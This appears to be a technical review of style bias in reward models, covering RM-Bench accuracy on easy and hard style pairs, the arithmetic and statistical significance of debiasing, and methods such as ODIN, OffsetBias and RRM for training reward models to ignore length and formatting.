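| Safety, should refuse | 98.9 | 98.8 | 97.2 |

A Hard score of 46.6 is near chance only because it combines an average of 31 percent in chat, math and code with 93 percent in safety. Style hardly matters in safety because a refusal and a compliant answer differ so much in content.

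The model also seems to fail in chat and code for different reasons. In chat, it detects most of the planted errors when the styles match, but usually prefers the wrong answer when that answer has the fuller style. In two of the three Hard chat comparisons, the wrong answer is at least ten times as long as the correct one. In code, the model is barely more accurate than guessing even when the styles match, so it usually prefers an incorrect answer that is a quarter or a third longer than the correct one.

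Liu and colleagues write that many reward models are "more akin to style preference models". That description fits some of the other models better than it fits Skywork. A Tülu reward model trained on Arena votes from 2023 scored 87.0 on easy comparisons, 54.2 on normal ones and 15.5 on hard ones, close to the pattern that scoring on style alone would produce. Liu and colleagues also report a moderate correlation between RM-Bench scores and the results of policies trained with PPO.

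A reward model can also have a strong style bias in one domain and almost none in another. InternLM2-20B-reward scored 64.9 on Easy and 67.4 on Hard in math, but 92.4 on Easy and 23.7 on Hard in chat.

### When Hard is easier than Easy

SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a policy trained with DPO, scored 57.5 on Easy, 67.6 on Normal and 69.4 on Hard. Its Hard score is almost 23 points above Skywork's, but scoring higher on Hard than on Easy is evidence of the opposite bias, a preference for concise or plain answers. On matched pairs, SOLAR was seven points less accurate than Skywork.

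A bias toward plainer styles also causes errors. SOLAR ranked the refusal of a harmful request above the harmful answer only 46.7 percent of the time when the refusal was in the fuller style, but 95.7 percent of the time when the harmful answer was. SOLAR also scored higher on Hard than on Easy in chat and math, but in code it scored 56.0 on Easy and 42.5 on Hard.

Liu and colleagues also tested pairs of models trained on the same preference data, one as an ordinary reward model and the other with DPO. With HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons of chatbot answers, the reward model scored 69.2 on Easy and 49.7 on Hard, while the DPO policy scored 53.6 and 69.6. The data alone therefore doesn't determine which style a model prefers. The two models may differ because a DPO policy's implied reward is a sum of terms, one for each token in the answer, so longer answers score lower if those terms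 are negative on average.

The DPO policies had higher average accuracy than the ordinary reward models on all four datasets in this comparison, by two to five points, and Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO models may make good reward models. Without the reference model, however, the DPO policies fell below the ordinary reward models on all four datasets.

### Separate scores for correctness and verbosity

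One remedy for a reward model that confuses length with quality is to have it score the two separately. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gives each answer several scores, including one for correctness and one for verbosity. Its overall RM-Bench scores were 81.0 on Easy, 71.4 on Normal and 56.1 on Hard. The Hard score was the highest among the ten models with the best averages.

Liu and colleagues plotted the correctness and verbosity scores of the concise and detailed plain answers. Ideally, correct answers would have higher correctness scores at either length, and detailed answers would have higher verbosity scores whether they were correct or incorrect. Correctness scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones only in safety. The scores of the two groups overlapped heavily in math and code.

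Liu and colleagues conclude that the model has difficulty separating correctness from other factors. Another, simpler explanation for the overlap is that the model often failed to detect the error. Its accuracy on matched pairs was only about 60 percent in both math and code. A verbosity score may account for some of the preference for length, but it can't help a reward model determine whether a program works.

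### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The gap between Easy and Hard has nearly closed for the best reward models, though not for reward models in general.

| Model | Year of result | How it judges | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy − Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | Scores each answer | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 2025 | Reasons, then picks one | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 12.8 |
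| Flexible Principles ScalarRM | 2025 | Scores each answer on a stated criterion | 85.5 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 5.0 |
| Flexible Principles GenRM | 2025 | Reasons, then scores each answer on a stated criterion | 88.9 | 86.4 | 83.4 | 5.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | Scores each answer | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 2025 | Scores each answer | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |
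| Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM | 2026 | Compares two answers | 94.0 | 90.5 | 77.4 | 16.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, standard training | 2026 | Scores each answer | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |

The highest Hard score here, 93.5, is from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose models were trained on about 26 million curated preference pairs. The "40M" variant also used discarded pairs with their labels reversed. It also led on six other benchmarks, so it is less likely to be overfitted to RM-Bench. The starting model also matters, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version reached only 70.1 on Hard.

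Reasoning before judging also helps. Chen, Li and colleagues (*RM-R1*, 2025) trained models that first decide whether a prompt is a reasoning task and, if so, solve it before comparing the answers. Their best model reached 91.8 percent in math and 74.1 percent in code, averaged over all nine comparisons. GPT-4o, judging answers it had mostly written itself, scored 58.7 percent on Hard in their tests.

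The two Flexible Principles models come from *RLBFF* (2025). They judge whether an answer meets a criterion named in the prompt, such as "correctness of answer" for math. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers scored 89.2 on Easy and 64.2 on Hard. The scalar Flexible Principles model scored almost 4 points lower on Easy and 16 points higher on Hard. The criteria help it somewhat, because they differ between the two halves of safety and so hint at whether to favour a refusal. But when every prompt used "accuracy of information" as the criterion, its Hard score fell only from 80.5 to 79.6.

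Ordinary training on widely used data still produces the pattern seen in 2024. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained Gemma 2 9B on a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 pairs as the baseline for a debiasing experiment. The baseline model's Hard accuracy, averaged over five training runs, was 21.4 percent in math and 29.1 percent in code.

These scores are not strictly comparable. A judge that sees both answers can look for where they disagree, whereas a scalar reward model scores each answer alone. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which lists the Qwen3-Nemotron result, warns against directly comparing scores from the two kinds of model.

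Reported scores also differ in how they are averaged. According to Wang and colleagues, the official code pools the two halves of safety and then weights the four domains equally. Averaging over items instead gives math and safety most of the weight. *RLBFF* describes one model whose reported score of 86.4 fell to 83.1 when the domains were weighted equally.

The re-scored results for older models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* look like item averages too. Its overall scores for ArmoRM, OffsetBias-RM and InternLM2-20B are 1.5 to 3.8 points higher than the domain averages published elsewhere, but averaging the older domain results over items matches its scores to within a quarter of a point. InternLM2-20B's Hard score rises from 50.7 to 62.8. If the new Skywork models' scores are also item averages, their Hard accuracy averaged by domain is probably a little lower than the table shows. The best one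 scores 93.5, so a small correction would still leave it far above the 2024 models.

### What the design leaves open

Using GPT-4o to write both answers removes a cue that helped reward models on RewardBench's chat pairs, where different models wrote the two answers. But it also makes the results depend on one model's mistakes and layout, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge and plan to address by adding other models. The cue remains in the "should refuse" half of the safety section, where a different model wrote the harmful answers. The errors in the chat section were inserted deliberately, which may make them easier to detect than natural ones, as Malik and colleagues found on RewardBench 2.

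The three styles form a single scale from short and plain to long and formatted. RM-Bench has no concise answers with markdown, so Easy, Normal and Hard can't separate a preference for length from one for formatting. It also doesn't test other preferences, such as the strong preference for code without explanation that Liu and colleagues noticed in one Tülu reward model. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of more varied preferences with four style-controlled answers per item, the best of 24 reward models ranked only 70 percent of pairs correctly.

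The rewriting also changed content. GPT-4o had instructions to remove only the markdown, but the plain safety answers are less than half as long as the markdown ones, a larger difference than removing asterisks and header symbols could explain. In the published example about Schrödinger's cat, the correct markdown answer explains the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter and the poison, and the plain version omits all three. Some of the apparent preference for markdown may therefore be a preference for fuller explanations.

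Shortening an incorrect answer can remove evidence of its error. One code problem asks for the integer closest to a number, with ties rounded away from zero. The incorrect program uses Python's built-in rounding, which doesn't round ties this way. The detailed version includes the false claim that it does, which a reward model could catch. The concise version contains only the faulty code.

In chat, a 40-token summary could omit the planted error, or GPT-4o could correct it while shortening the answer. The RM-Bench paper describes checks on the original answers but none on the shortened ones. By contrast, the rewriting prompt in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a study of LLM judges, includes an instruction not to correct factual errors.

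A lost error would affect Easy and Normal accuracy but not Hard, because no Hard comparison uses the concise incorrect answer. Hard accuracy has a different problem. Two of its three comparisons set the concise correct answer against a longer incorrect one. In chat, the correct answer is often a single sentence, while the incorrect one is several paragraphs with one mistake. A reader who wanted a full explanation might reasonably prefer the longer answer, but RM-Bench would count that choice as wrong.

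## Why removing a format preference can raise or lower accuracy

Removing a reward model's preference for long or formatted answers fixes its errors on some pairs and causes new errors on others. The net change in accuracy depends on how many pairs of each kind the benchmark contains, so the same correction can raise the model's accuracy on one benchmark and lower it on another.

### The arithmetic of a changed score

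Let w_a, w_m and w_o be the shares of aligned, matched and opposed pairs in a benchmark, and let a, m and o be the reward model's accuracy on each kind. Then

accuracy = w_a × a + w_m × m + w_o × o.

Removing the style preference lowers a, because the better answer loses its bonus on aligned pairs, and raises o, because the worse answer loses its bonus on opposed pairs. It should not change m.

RM-Bench, which has correct and incorrect answers in three styles, gives realistic accuracy values for each type of pair. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.0 on aligned pairs, 74.7 on matched and 46.6 on opposed. Suppose a perfect correction brings all three scores to 74.7.

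| Aligned / matched / opposed pairs | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 70.1 | 74.7 | +4.6 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 percent | 80.5 | 74.7 | −5.8 |
| 10 / 30 / 60 percent | 59.3 | 74.7 | +15.4 |

The reward model improves by the same amount in all three rows, but someone who saw only the second row would conclude that debiasing had made it worse.

Accuracy rises if the gain on opposed pairs is larger than the loss on aligned ones:

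w_o × (m − o) > w_a × (a − m), or w_a / w_o < (m − o) / (a − m).

For this model, the right-hand side is 28.1 / 14.3, or about 2. Debiasing raises the model's score if the benchmark has fewer than about two aligned pairs for every opposed one. The share of matched pairs affects the size of the change but not its direction.

This calculation assumes that the labels are right, that the correction removes the whole format preference and nothing else, and that errors are equally hard to detect in all three groups. RM-Bench comes close to meeting the last condition because the same error appears in every combination of styles. In an ordinary benchmark, errors may be easier to detect in the aligned pairs.

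### Why the break-even point isn't one to one

In aligned pairs, where the better answer also has the preferred style, that answer usually scores higher on content too, so it often still wins without the style bonus. In opposed pairs, where the worse answer has the preferred style, many of the scores are close enough that removing the bonus reverses the ranking.

The imbalance is greater when the reward model is good at judging content. In Liu and colleagues' domain scores for the Skywork model, the break-even ratio is 3.1 in chat (80 percent accuracy on matched pairs), 1.7 in math (66 percent) and 1.4 in code (57 percent). A reward model that judged content no better than chance would lose about as much on aligned pairs as it gained on opposed ones.

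A simple model shows the same pattern. Suppose the better answer's lead on content is normally distributed with a mean of c standard deviations, and the favoured style adds b standard deviations to an answer's score. Accuracy is then Φ(c + b) on aligned pairs, Φ(c) on matched pairs and Φ(c − b) on opposed pairs, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. From the Skywork scores, c is about 0.67 and b is roughly 0.65. These values give a break-even ratio of 1.5, so the model explains only part of the observed ratio of 2.

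The model also has a less obvious consequence. The style bonus that maximises accuracy is

b = ln(w_a / w_o) / 2c,

which is zero only when aligned and opposed pairs are equally common. With two aligned pairs for every opposed one, the best bonus is about 0.52. A developer who adjusted the strength of a correction to maximise accuracy on such a benchmark would remove only about a fifth of the preference and leave the rest in place.

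Whether a pair counts as aligned depends on the reward model as well as the benchmark. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports significant length-related biases in every reward model it tested, but the biases varied considerably in direction and size. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, for example, favours plainer answers. If a correction made its Easy and Hard accuracy on RM-Bench equal to its Normal accuracy, SOLAR would gain 5.9 points on the 60/30/10 benchmark, where the Skywork model lost 5.8.

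### Published corrections

Real corrections are incomplete and imperfectly targeted. The table shows the change in RM-Bench accuracy, in percentage points, from two corrections by Wang and colleagues and from SteerRM, a method that needs no retraining. Wang and colleagues quote the SteerRM results for comparison.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, first version | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
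| Wang and colleagues, second version | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |
| SteerRM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 |

In the last two rows, the reward model gained almost two points on Hard for each point it lost on Easy, close to the ratio in the worked example. In the first row, it gained only one. The baseline scores were 87.6 on Easy, 70.6 on matched pairs and 42.4 on Hard, so a perfect correction, which would bring all three to 70.6, would have raised the overall score by 3.7 points. The first version removed most of the advantage on Easy but only half of the deficit on Hard. It also lowered the score on matched pairs by 1.5 points, which a pure change in style preference would not have done.

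RM-Bench gives Easy and Hard equal weight. On a benchmark that was 60% Easy, 30% Normal and 10% Hard, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy by 7.4 points for the first version and 2.2 for the second.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that every existing method it tested on RM-Bench lowered scores on Easy and raised them on Hard. It reports that its own method avoids the loss on pairs where the bias favours the better answer. This is possible if the better answers in those pairs were winning by more than the style bonus. Otherwise, the method must have left some of the preference in place or improved the reward model's judgment of content.

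Results on other datasets also fit the formula. Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench's chosen answers to be about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. For a reward model that favours length, opposed pairs should therefore be at least as common as aligned ones. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) corrected the scores of 33 reward models for length, and their RewardBench results rose by 3.11 points on average. Reward models with a stronger length preference gained more.

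Removing a length preference slightly lowered overall accuracy on a test set in which people had usually chosen the longer answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used about 5,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's data, and the chosen answer was longer in 58 percent of them. The paper's correction lowered accuracy on the pairs where people chose the longer answer and raised it on the pairs where they chose the shorter one.

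A split of 58 to 42 is a ratio of 1.4, well below the Skywork model's break-even point of 2. But accuracy on human preferences tends to be lower, which brings the break-even point closer to 1. If accuracy on matched pairs is 65 percent and the style bonus is unchanged, the break-even point is about 1.3 under the bell-curve model, so we would expect roughly this result, a small loss of accuracy.

### The two halves of Safety

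RewardBench's Safety category has 250 pairs in which the right answer is to help and 490 in which it is to refuse. If helpful and harmful answers are both longer than refusals, removing a reward model's preference for length lowers its accuracy on the first group and raises it on the second.

Suppose that a corrected reward model gets 20 more of the 250 harmless-request pairs wrong and 20 more of the 490 harmful-request pairs right. Its Safety score stays the same, but its accuracy falls by 8 points on harmless requests and rises by 4 on harmful ones. The model now favours refusals more often, which some developers would welcome and others would want to undo.

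The published data on formatting fit this account. Zhang and colleagues report that only the rejected answer contains a list in 8.36 percent of Safety pairs, and only the chosen answer does in 3.68 percent. The first figure is 2.3 times the second, and refusing is the right answer in about twice as many pairs as complying is. We would expect this pattern if lists appear mainly in answers that comply with the request, though that is an inference from the totals. The percentages are also approximate, since the same table lists 0.04 percent for one kind of bold pair in Safety, which would be less than one pair out of 740.

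Answer lengths in RM-Bench are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The published averages combine the two halves of safety. In the markdown style, correct answers average 385 tokens and incorrect ones 438. If we assume that complying answers have the same average length in both halves, and likewise for refusals, these averages imply about 500 tokens for compliance and 320 for refusal. In the concise style, the same calculation gives 34 and 20. The assumption is rough because a different language model wrote the harmful answers.

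RM-Bench's refusals are therefore probably shorter than its other answers but far from brief, because GPT-4o added advice to them. For example, when it refused to explain how to bomb an enemy base in the video game Battlefield 3, it offered tips on teamwork and respecting other players. The difference in length can be much larger in RewardBench, where some pairs use a stock apology of only seven words. Other RewardBench refusals are fuller, including those from GPT-3.5, which Lambert and colleagues found more varied and detailed than GPT-4's.

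The first correction by Wang and colleagues made accuracy on RM-Bench's harmless requests collapse. These requests are 157 of the 441 safety items, and safety is one of four equally weighted domains. Even a fall from 100 percent to zero would therefore explain only about 9 of the 14 points lost on Easy overall. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this by retraining with those pairs treated differently. Their second version set separate targets for each domain and lost much less accuracy on Easy.

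Safety also breaks an assumption behind some length corrections. Huang and colleagues' method assumes that the true difference in quality between two answers averages zero regardless of length. In Safety, the longer answer is usually right for harmless requests and wrong for harmful ones. The assumption therefore probably fails in both halves, although the two errors partly cancel when one correction covers the whole benchmark.

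### How much of a change could be chance

A benchmark contains only a sample of the prompts its builders could have chosen, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For an accuracy p on n independent pairs, the usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The table applies this to the reward model that Zhang and colleagues used as the baseline for their debiasing experiments.

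| RewardBench category | Pairs | Accuracy | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 98.3 | ±1.3 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 71.4 | ±4.1 |
| Safety | 740 | 83.1 | ±2.7 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 85.1 | ±2.0 |

The margin for Reasoning accounts for math and code being weighted equally. The average of the four categories has a margin of about 1.4 points. All of these margins are slightly too small because Zhang and colleagues removed some pairs before testing.

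The formula is also less accurate for scores near 0 or 100. A Chat score of 98.3 means about six errors, and an exact calculation gives a lopsided range from about 96.4 to 99.4. In Reasoning, the 984 code pairs come from only 164 problems, each in six programming languages. If a reward model tended to succeed or fail on a problem in all six languages, the margin of error could be as large as 3.2 points.

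A version of this reward model trained to ignore bold text and lists scored 97.2, 72.8, 82.9 and 89.7. Only the Reasoning score changed by more than its margin. Its gain of 4.6 points is hard to attribute to removing a format preference, because fewer than 1 percent of Reasoning pairs had a list or bold text in just one answer, and Zhang and colleagues had removed those pairs. The new training objective may have changed something else, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

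Lambert and colleagues reported no error bars for RewardBench because scores vary little when the same model is evaluated again. This is true, but it doesn't account for the choice of prompts or variation between training runs. Over the five training runs by Wang and colleagues, the standard deviation of Easy accuracy was 0.3 points for the baseline and 3.0 for the first corrected version, so a single run of that version could easily have scored several points higher or lower.

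### Comparing two versions on the same pairs

The margins above apply to one score at a time. Two versions of a reward model get the same result on most pairs in a benchmark, so only the pairs whose result changed give evidence about which version is better. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only those pairs.

Suppose a reward model gets 326 of the 456 Chat Hard pairs right before a correction and 342 after it, so its accuracy rises from 71.5 to 75.0 percent. If we treated the scores as two separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be 5.7 points, and a gain of 3.5 points would be unconvincing. But the same two totals can result from very different numbers of pairs switching from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

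| | Few results change | Many results change |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 318 | 252 |
| Wrong, then right | 24 | 90 |
| Right, then wrong | 8 | 74 |
| Wrong both times | 106 | 40 |
| McNemar p-value | 0.007 | 0.24 |

If neither version were really better, each changed result would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would then occur about 7 times in 1,000, so it would be surprising, but a split of 90 to 74 would not be.

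Debiasing is designed to change results in both directions, so a test on all the pairs together could find no significant difference even if the correction had worked well. Testing the aligned and opposed pairs separately is more informative, because the changes in the two groups should go in opposite directions.

On RM-Bench, the nine comparisons for a prompt reuse the same six answers, so they are not independent. The basic unit for a significance test should therefore be the prompt. Even a very small p-value applies only to the two trained models being compared. It doesn't show that repeating the training would produce the same gain.

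### When the labels themselves reflect style

In the arithmetic so far, we have treated every label as correct. If labellers favoured long or formatted answers, a reward model can agree with them less often and still judge quality better.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 pairs, 600 have one clearly better answer and correct labels. In the other 400, the answers are equally good, and labellers picked the longer one 60 percent of the time. A reward model with a length preference gets 480 of the first group right and always picks the longer answer in the second, which matches 240 labels, so its accuracy is 72.0 percent. After debiasing, it gets 498 of the first group right but matches only 200 labels in the second, as a coin toss would. Its accuracy falls to 69.8 percent, even though it picks the better answer more often when there is one.

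Zhao and colleagues interpret the small drop in their own results as the loss of a shortcut. They point out that ranking answers by length alone would get every pair with a longer chosen answer right without any understanding of the text, so a lower score on those pairs can mean that the reward model has stopped relying on length. But the same pattern would appear if people had preferred many of the longer answers for good reasons and the correction had removed useful information. Accuracy on the two groups of pairs can't distinguish these explanations, because both groups use the same human labels. Programs with unit tests could help, because their labels don't depend on anyone's taste.

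RewardBench has some labels of this kind too. Chat Hard includes 37 pairs from MT-Bench in which GPT-4 rated one answer slightly higher than the other. Lambert and colleagues note that these "mostly entailed style differences", such as short against long answers, and that they accepted GPT-4's choice if there was a reason for it. Starling-RM-34B got 91.9 percent of these pairs right, although it did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs in the same category. If debiasing reversed ten of its correct choices, its Chat Hard score would fall by 2.2 points, and it would be debatable whether any of those changes was a mistake.

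Removing suspect pairs avoids this problem but creates another. Zhang and colleagues dropped every pair in which only one answer had bold text or a list, because the format might have influenced the label. This leaves almost no aligned or opposed pairs for those two features, so the formula predicts almost no change in accuracy, however strong the original preference was. A steady score on the remaining pairs is good evidence that the reward model can still judge content, but it can't be used to measure how many errors the format preference used to cause.

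## Training reward models to ignore length and formatting

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to ignore bold text and lists, then measured how much of the preference for this formatting remained and how accuracy changed in each RewardBench category. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and used preference pairs from UltraFeedback. On pairs edited to differ only in formatting, the reward model without a correction scored the bold version higher in 89.0 percent of cases and the version with a list higher in 92.5 percent.

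### Two scores instead of one

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, had developed the basic method for length. The reward model has two output layers, or heads, instead of one, and both read the same internal representation of an answer. One produces a quality score q and the other a format score f. Training fits their sum to the preference pairs:

ranking loss = −log σ( [q(chosen) + f(chosen)] − [q(rejected) + f(rejected)] ).

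The format score can absorb whatever formatting explains about the labels, leaving the rest to the quality score. But the ranking loss alone doesn't determine which head does which job, so Zhang and colleagues add a penalty:

penalty = |corr(q, n)| − corr(f, n).

Here n is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, and corr is the correlation over a batch of answers. The penalty is lowest, at −1, when q is uncorrelated with n and f has a correlation of 1 with n. The coefficient λ weights the penalty relative to the ranking loss.

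After training, a developer should discard f and use q alone. The paper's tests almost certainly used q, although its text says they used the format score, f. Training pushes f to rise with the amount of formatting, so a reward model that used f should almost always prefer the formatted version, but the corrected models preferred it only slightly more than half the time. *ODIN* also keeps the quality head and discards the other.

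### Why rare formatting causes trouble

Every answer has a length, but Zhang and colleagues report that fewer than 2 percent have bold text. They trained on batches of 128 pairs. If 1 percent of answers had bold text, 28 percent of batches would have none in their chosen answers. In those batches, the bold-text count n would be zero for every chosen answer, and the correlation would be undefined because its formula divides by the spread of n.

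Another 36 percent of batches would have exactly one bold answer among the chosen ones. The correlation between q and n then reduces to

(q of the bold answer − average q) / (s × √127),

where s is the standard deviation of q in the batch. The easiest way to shrink it is to move that one answer's score towards the average, however good or bad the answer is. A good answer loses reward and a bad one gains it, and neither change has much to do with bold text.

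Zhang and colleagues' fix, which they call reordering, is to separate pairs with the formatting from pairs without it before forming batches. They apply the penalty only to batches with the formatting, because the correlation can't be measured in batches without it.

### Accuracy by category

The table shows most of the results. Its two preference columns give the percentage of edited pairs in which the formatted version won, and a dash means Zhang and colleagues didn't report that preference for that model.

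| Training | Bold preference | List preference | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Bold penalty, λ = 0.1 | 56.0 | – | 84.2 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| Bold penalty, λ = 0.1, reordered | 54.5 | – | 98.0 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| Bold penalty, λ = 0.2 | 53.5 | – | 81.5 | 60.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| List penalty, λ = 0.1 | – | 57.0 | 98.4 | 71.6 | 82.9 | 88.9 |
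| List penalty, λ = 0.2 | – | 55.0 | 92.7 | 67.9 | 76.3 | 84.8 |
| List penalty, λ = 0.2, reordered | – | 54.0 | 97.5 | 71.3 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Both penalties, λ = 0.2, reordered | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
| All formatted pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |

With λ = 0.1, the bold penalty removed most of the preference for bold text whether or not Zhang and colleagues reordered the data. The two win rates, 56.0 and 54.5 percent, differ by only three pairs out of 200. But Chat accuracy fell by 14.1 points without reordering and by 0.3 points with it.

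The list results fit the explanation less well. Lists are about 20 times as common as bold text, so nearly every batch of 128 answers should contain some, and the plain penalty should do little harm. It did little harm at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 0.2 Chat fell by 5.6 points and Safety by 6.8, and reordering recovered most of the loss. Batches without lists can't explain this unless the training code calculated the correlation over much smaller groups, such as the few answers on a single processor. *ODIN* describes pooling the scores from all processors to avoid small groups.

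### Lost ability or a lost shortcut

Accuracy on Chat fell by 14 points, which corresponds to about 50 pairs. Losing a preference for bold text can't explain this drop, because the test excluded pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list. Even before that exclusion, only about five Chat pairs (1.44 percent) had bold text in the chosen answer alone, and none had it in the rejected answer alone.

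Lists were also uncommon outside Safety. In Chat Hard, only the rejected answer had a list in 2.67 percent of pairs (about twelve), and only the chosen answer had one in 0.89 percent (about four). Removing a reward model's preference for bold text or lists would therefore barely change its score even on the complete RewardBench, except perhaps in Safety.

Results in the other categories also indicate that the plain penalty damaged the reward model's general judgment. Accuracy on Chat Hard fell by 8.1 points, although the rejected answers there are often the more polished ones, so a reward model that had only stopped relying on polish should have improved. The reordered version also lost its preference for bold text, but its accuracy did not fall. Some of the fall in Chat could still come from losing other cues to a strong model's style, such as length or tone, because those remained in the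 test.

The small gains with reordering are much less convincing than the losses without it. At λ = 0.1, the changes in Chat, Chat Hard and Safety amount to about one, five and two pairs, all well within sampling error. They are evidence that a developer can remove a reward model's preference for bold text with little or no loss of accuracy, but not that doing so improves the model.

On reasoning, by contrast, six corrected models, including two that the table leaves out, beat the uncorrected one by 2.2 to 4.6 points. But all six comparisons use the same uncorrected model, so one unlucky training run of that model could explain every gain.

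### Deleting the formatted pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tried deleting every training pair that contained bold text or a list, which removed 57 percent of the data. Both preferences disappeared, but every category lost between 3.7 and 7.6 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the smaller dataset, which is plausible. The deleted pairs may also have been more valuable than average, since complicated questions probably get structured answers more often. Training on a random 43 percent of the pairs would distinguish between these explanations.

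Deleting only some of the biased pairs might not be enough, because a few can bring the preference back. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues deleted the formatted pairs from the data, then added pairs that labelled the bold version of an answer as chosen, equal to 0.7 percent of the data. The win rate for bold text rose from 57.5 to 88.0 percent. Adding the same proportion of list pairs raised the win rate for lists from 51.0 to 77.5 percent.

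The starting figure of 57.5 percent also gives some idea of the noise. Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that deletion leaves some bias behind, but the model in the table had a win rate of 49.0 percent after what seems to be the same kind of deletion.

### Ranking language models with the corrected scores

Zhang and colleagues ranked eight language models on AlpacaEval prompts, first with the standard reward model and then with a debiased one. All four Llama-based models fell and the other four rose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from third to first, and Llama 3 70B from second to fifth. Arena's style control had also moved Claude models up.

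Parts of the new ranking are still hard to believe. An early version of GPT-4 Turbo rose only from eighth to seventh, behind a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their reward model, which is built on Llama, favours answers from Llama models. Penalties on bold text and lists don't target that preference.

### The original version for length

*ODIN* applied the two-head design to a reward model built on Vicuna-7B and trained on about 22,000 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written and human-ranked conversations. An additional loss term keeps the weights of the two heads orthogonal so that they use different parts of the internal representation. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on human comparisons fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent.

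| Pairs in the test set | Share of pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer longer | 66% | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Rejected answer longer | 34% | 39.3% | 45.4% |

We would expect this small overall loss from the mix of pairs. The reward model gained 6.1 points on the 34% of pairs with a longer rejected answer and lost 4.4 points on the other 66%. The net change is 0.34 × 6.1 − 0.66 × 4.4, or about −0.8 points.

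By the same figures, much of the length preference seems to have remained after the correction, despite the near-zero correlation. The reward model scored the longer answer higher in about 78 percent of pairs before the correction and about 73 percent after it, while people had chosen the longer answer in only 66 percent.

This may be because the penalty measures the correlation between reward and length among the chosen answers in a batch, and separately among the rejected ones, but never compares two answers to the same prompt. Rewards can therefore be uncorrelated with length across prompts and still favour the longer answer within each pair. Zhang and colleagues' penalty has the same form, but their edited pairs compare two versions of one answer, so they would have revealed a remaining preference for bold text.

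### Adding pairs that work against the bias

Another approach keeps the reward model's design unchanged and adds training pairs in which the usual style cues don't indicate the better answer. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) created 8,504 pairs whose rejected answers are well written but seriously wrong.

In 3,062 of these pairs, the rejected answer is off topic because GPT-4 wrote an instruction similar to the original and answered that instead. The chosen answer, from a weaker model or an existing dataset, responds to the original. In the other pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate fault, such as a false statement or a missing part. Park and colleagues discarded pairs that two existing judges both got right. They then trained a reward model on the new pairs and some of FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM's original data, and blended its weights with FsfairX's to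 preserve what FsfairX had learned.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, reused existing answers instead of writing new ones. For each prompt, they drew answers from two other prompts and labelled the new combinations by three rules:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stays.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie.

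Suppose bold text is more common in the chosen answers. The method reuses many of those bold answers as rejected answers to other prompts, so bold text no longer predicts the winner as well. It doesn't require a list of biases in advance. The method produces 14 new pairs for every original one, and Liu, Xiong and colleagues kept only a sample of those on which the ordinary reward model's predictions were clearly off. The training set still grew from 700,000 to 2.4 million pairs, so the new reward model also trained on much more data.

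| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias (Park and colleagues) | 99.4 → 97.2 | 65.1 → 80.7 | 87.8 → 89.0 | 86.4 → 90.6 |
| RRM (Liu, Xiong and colleagues) | 97.8 → 96.5 | 51.5 → 65.6 | 78.5 → 83.9 | 94.6 → 90.6 |

OffsetBias and RRM both lowered Chat scores slightly and raised Chat Hard scores by 14 to 16 points. On Chat Hard, OffsetBias ranked 71 more pairs correctly and RRM 64 more, far more than sampling error could explain. It is less clear that these gains come from weaker style preferences, because most rejected answers in Chat Hard respond to a slightly different prompt, and both methods train the reward model on examples of that mistake.

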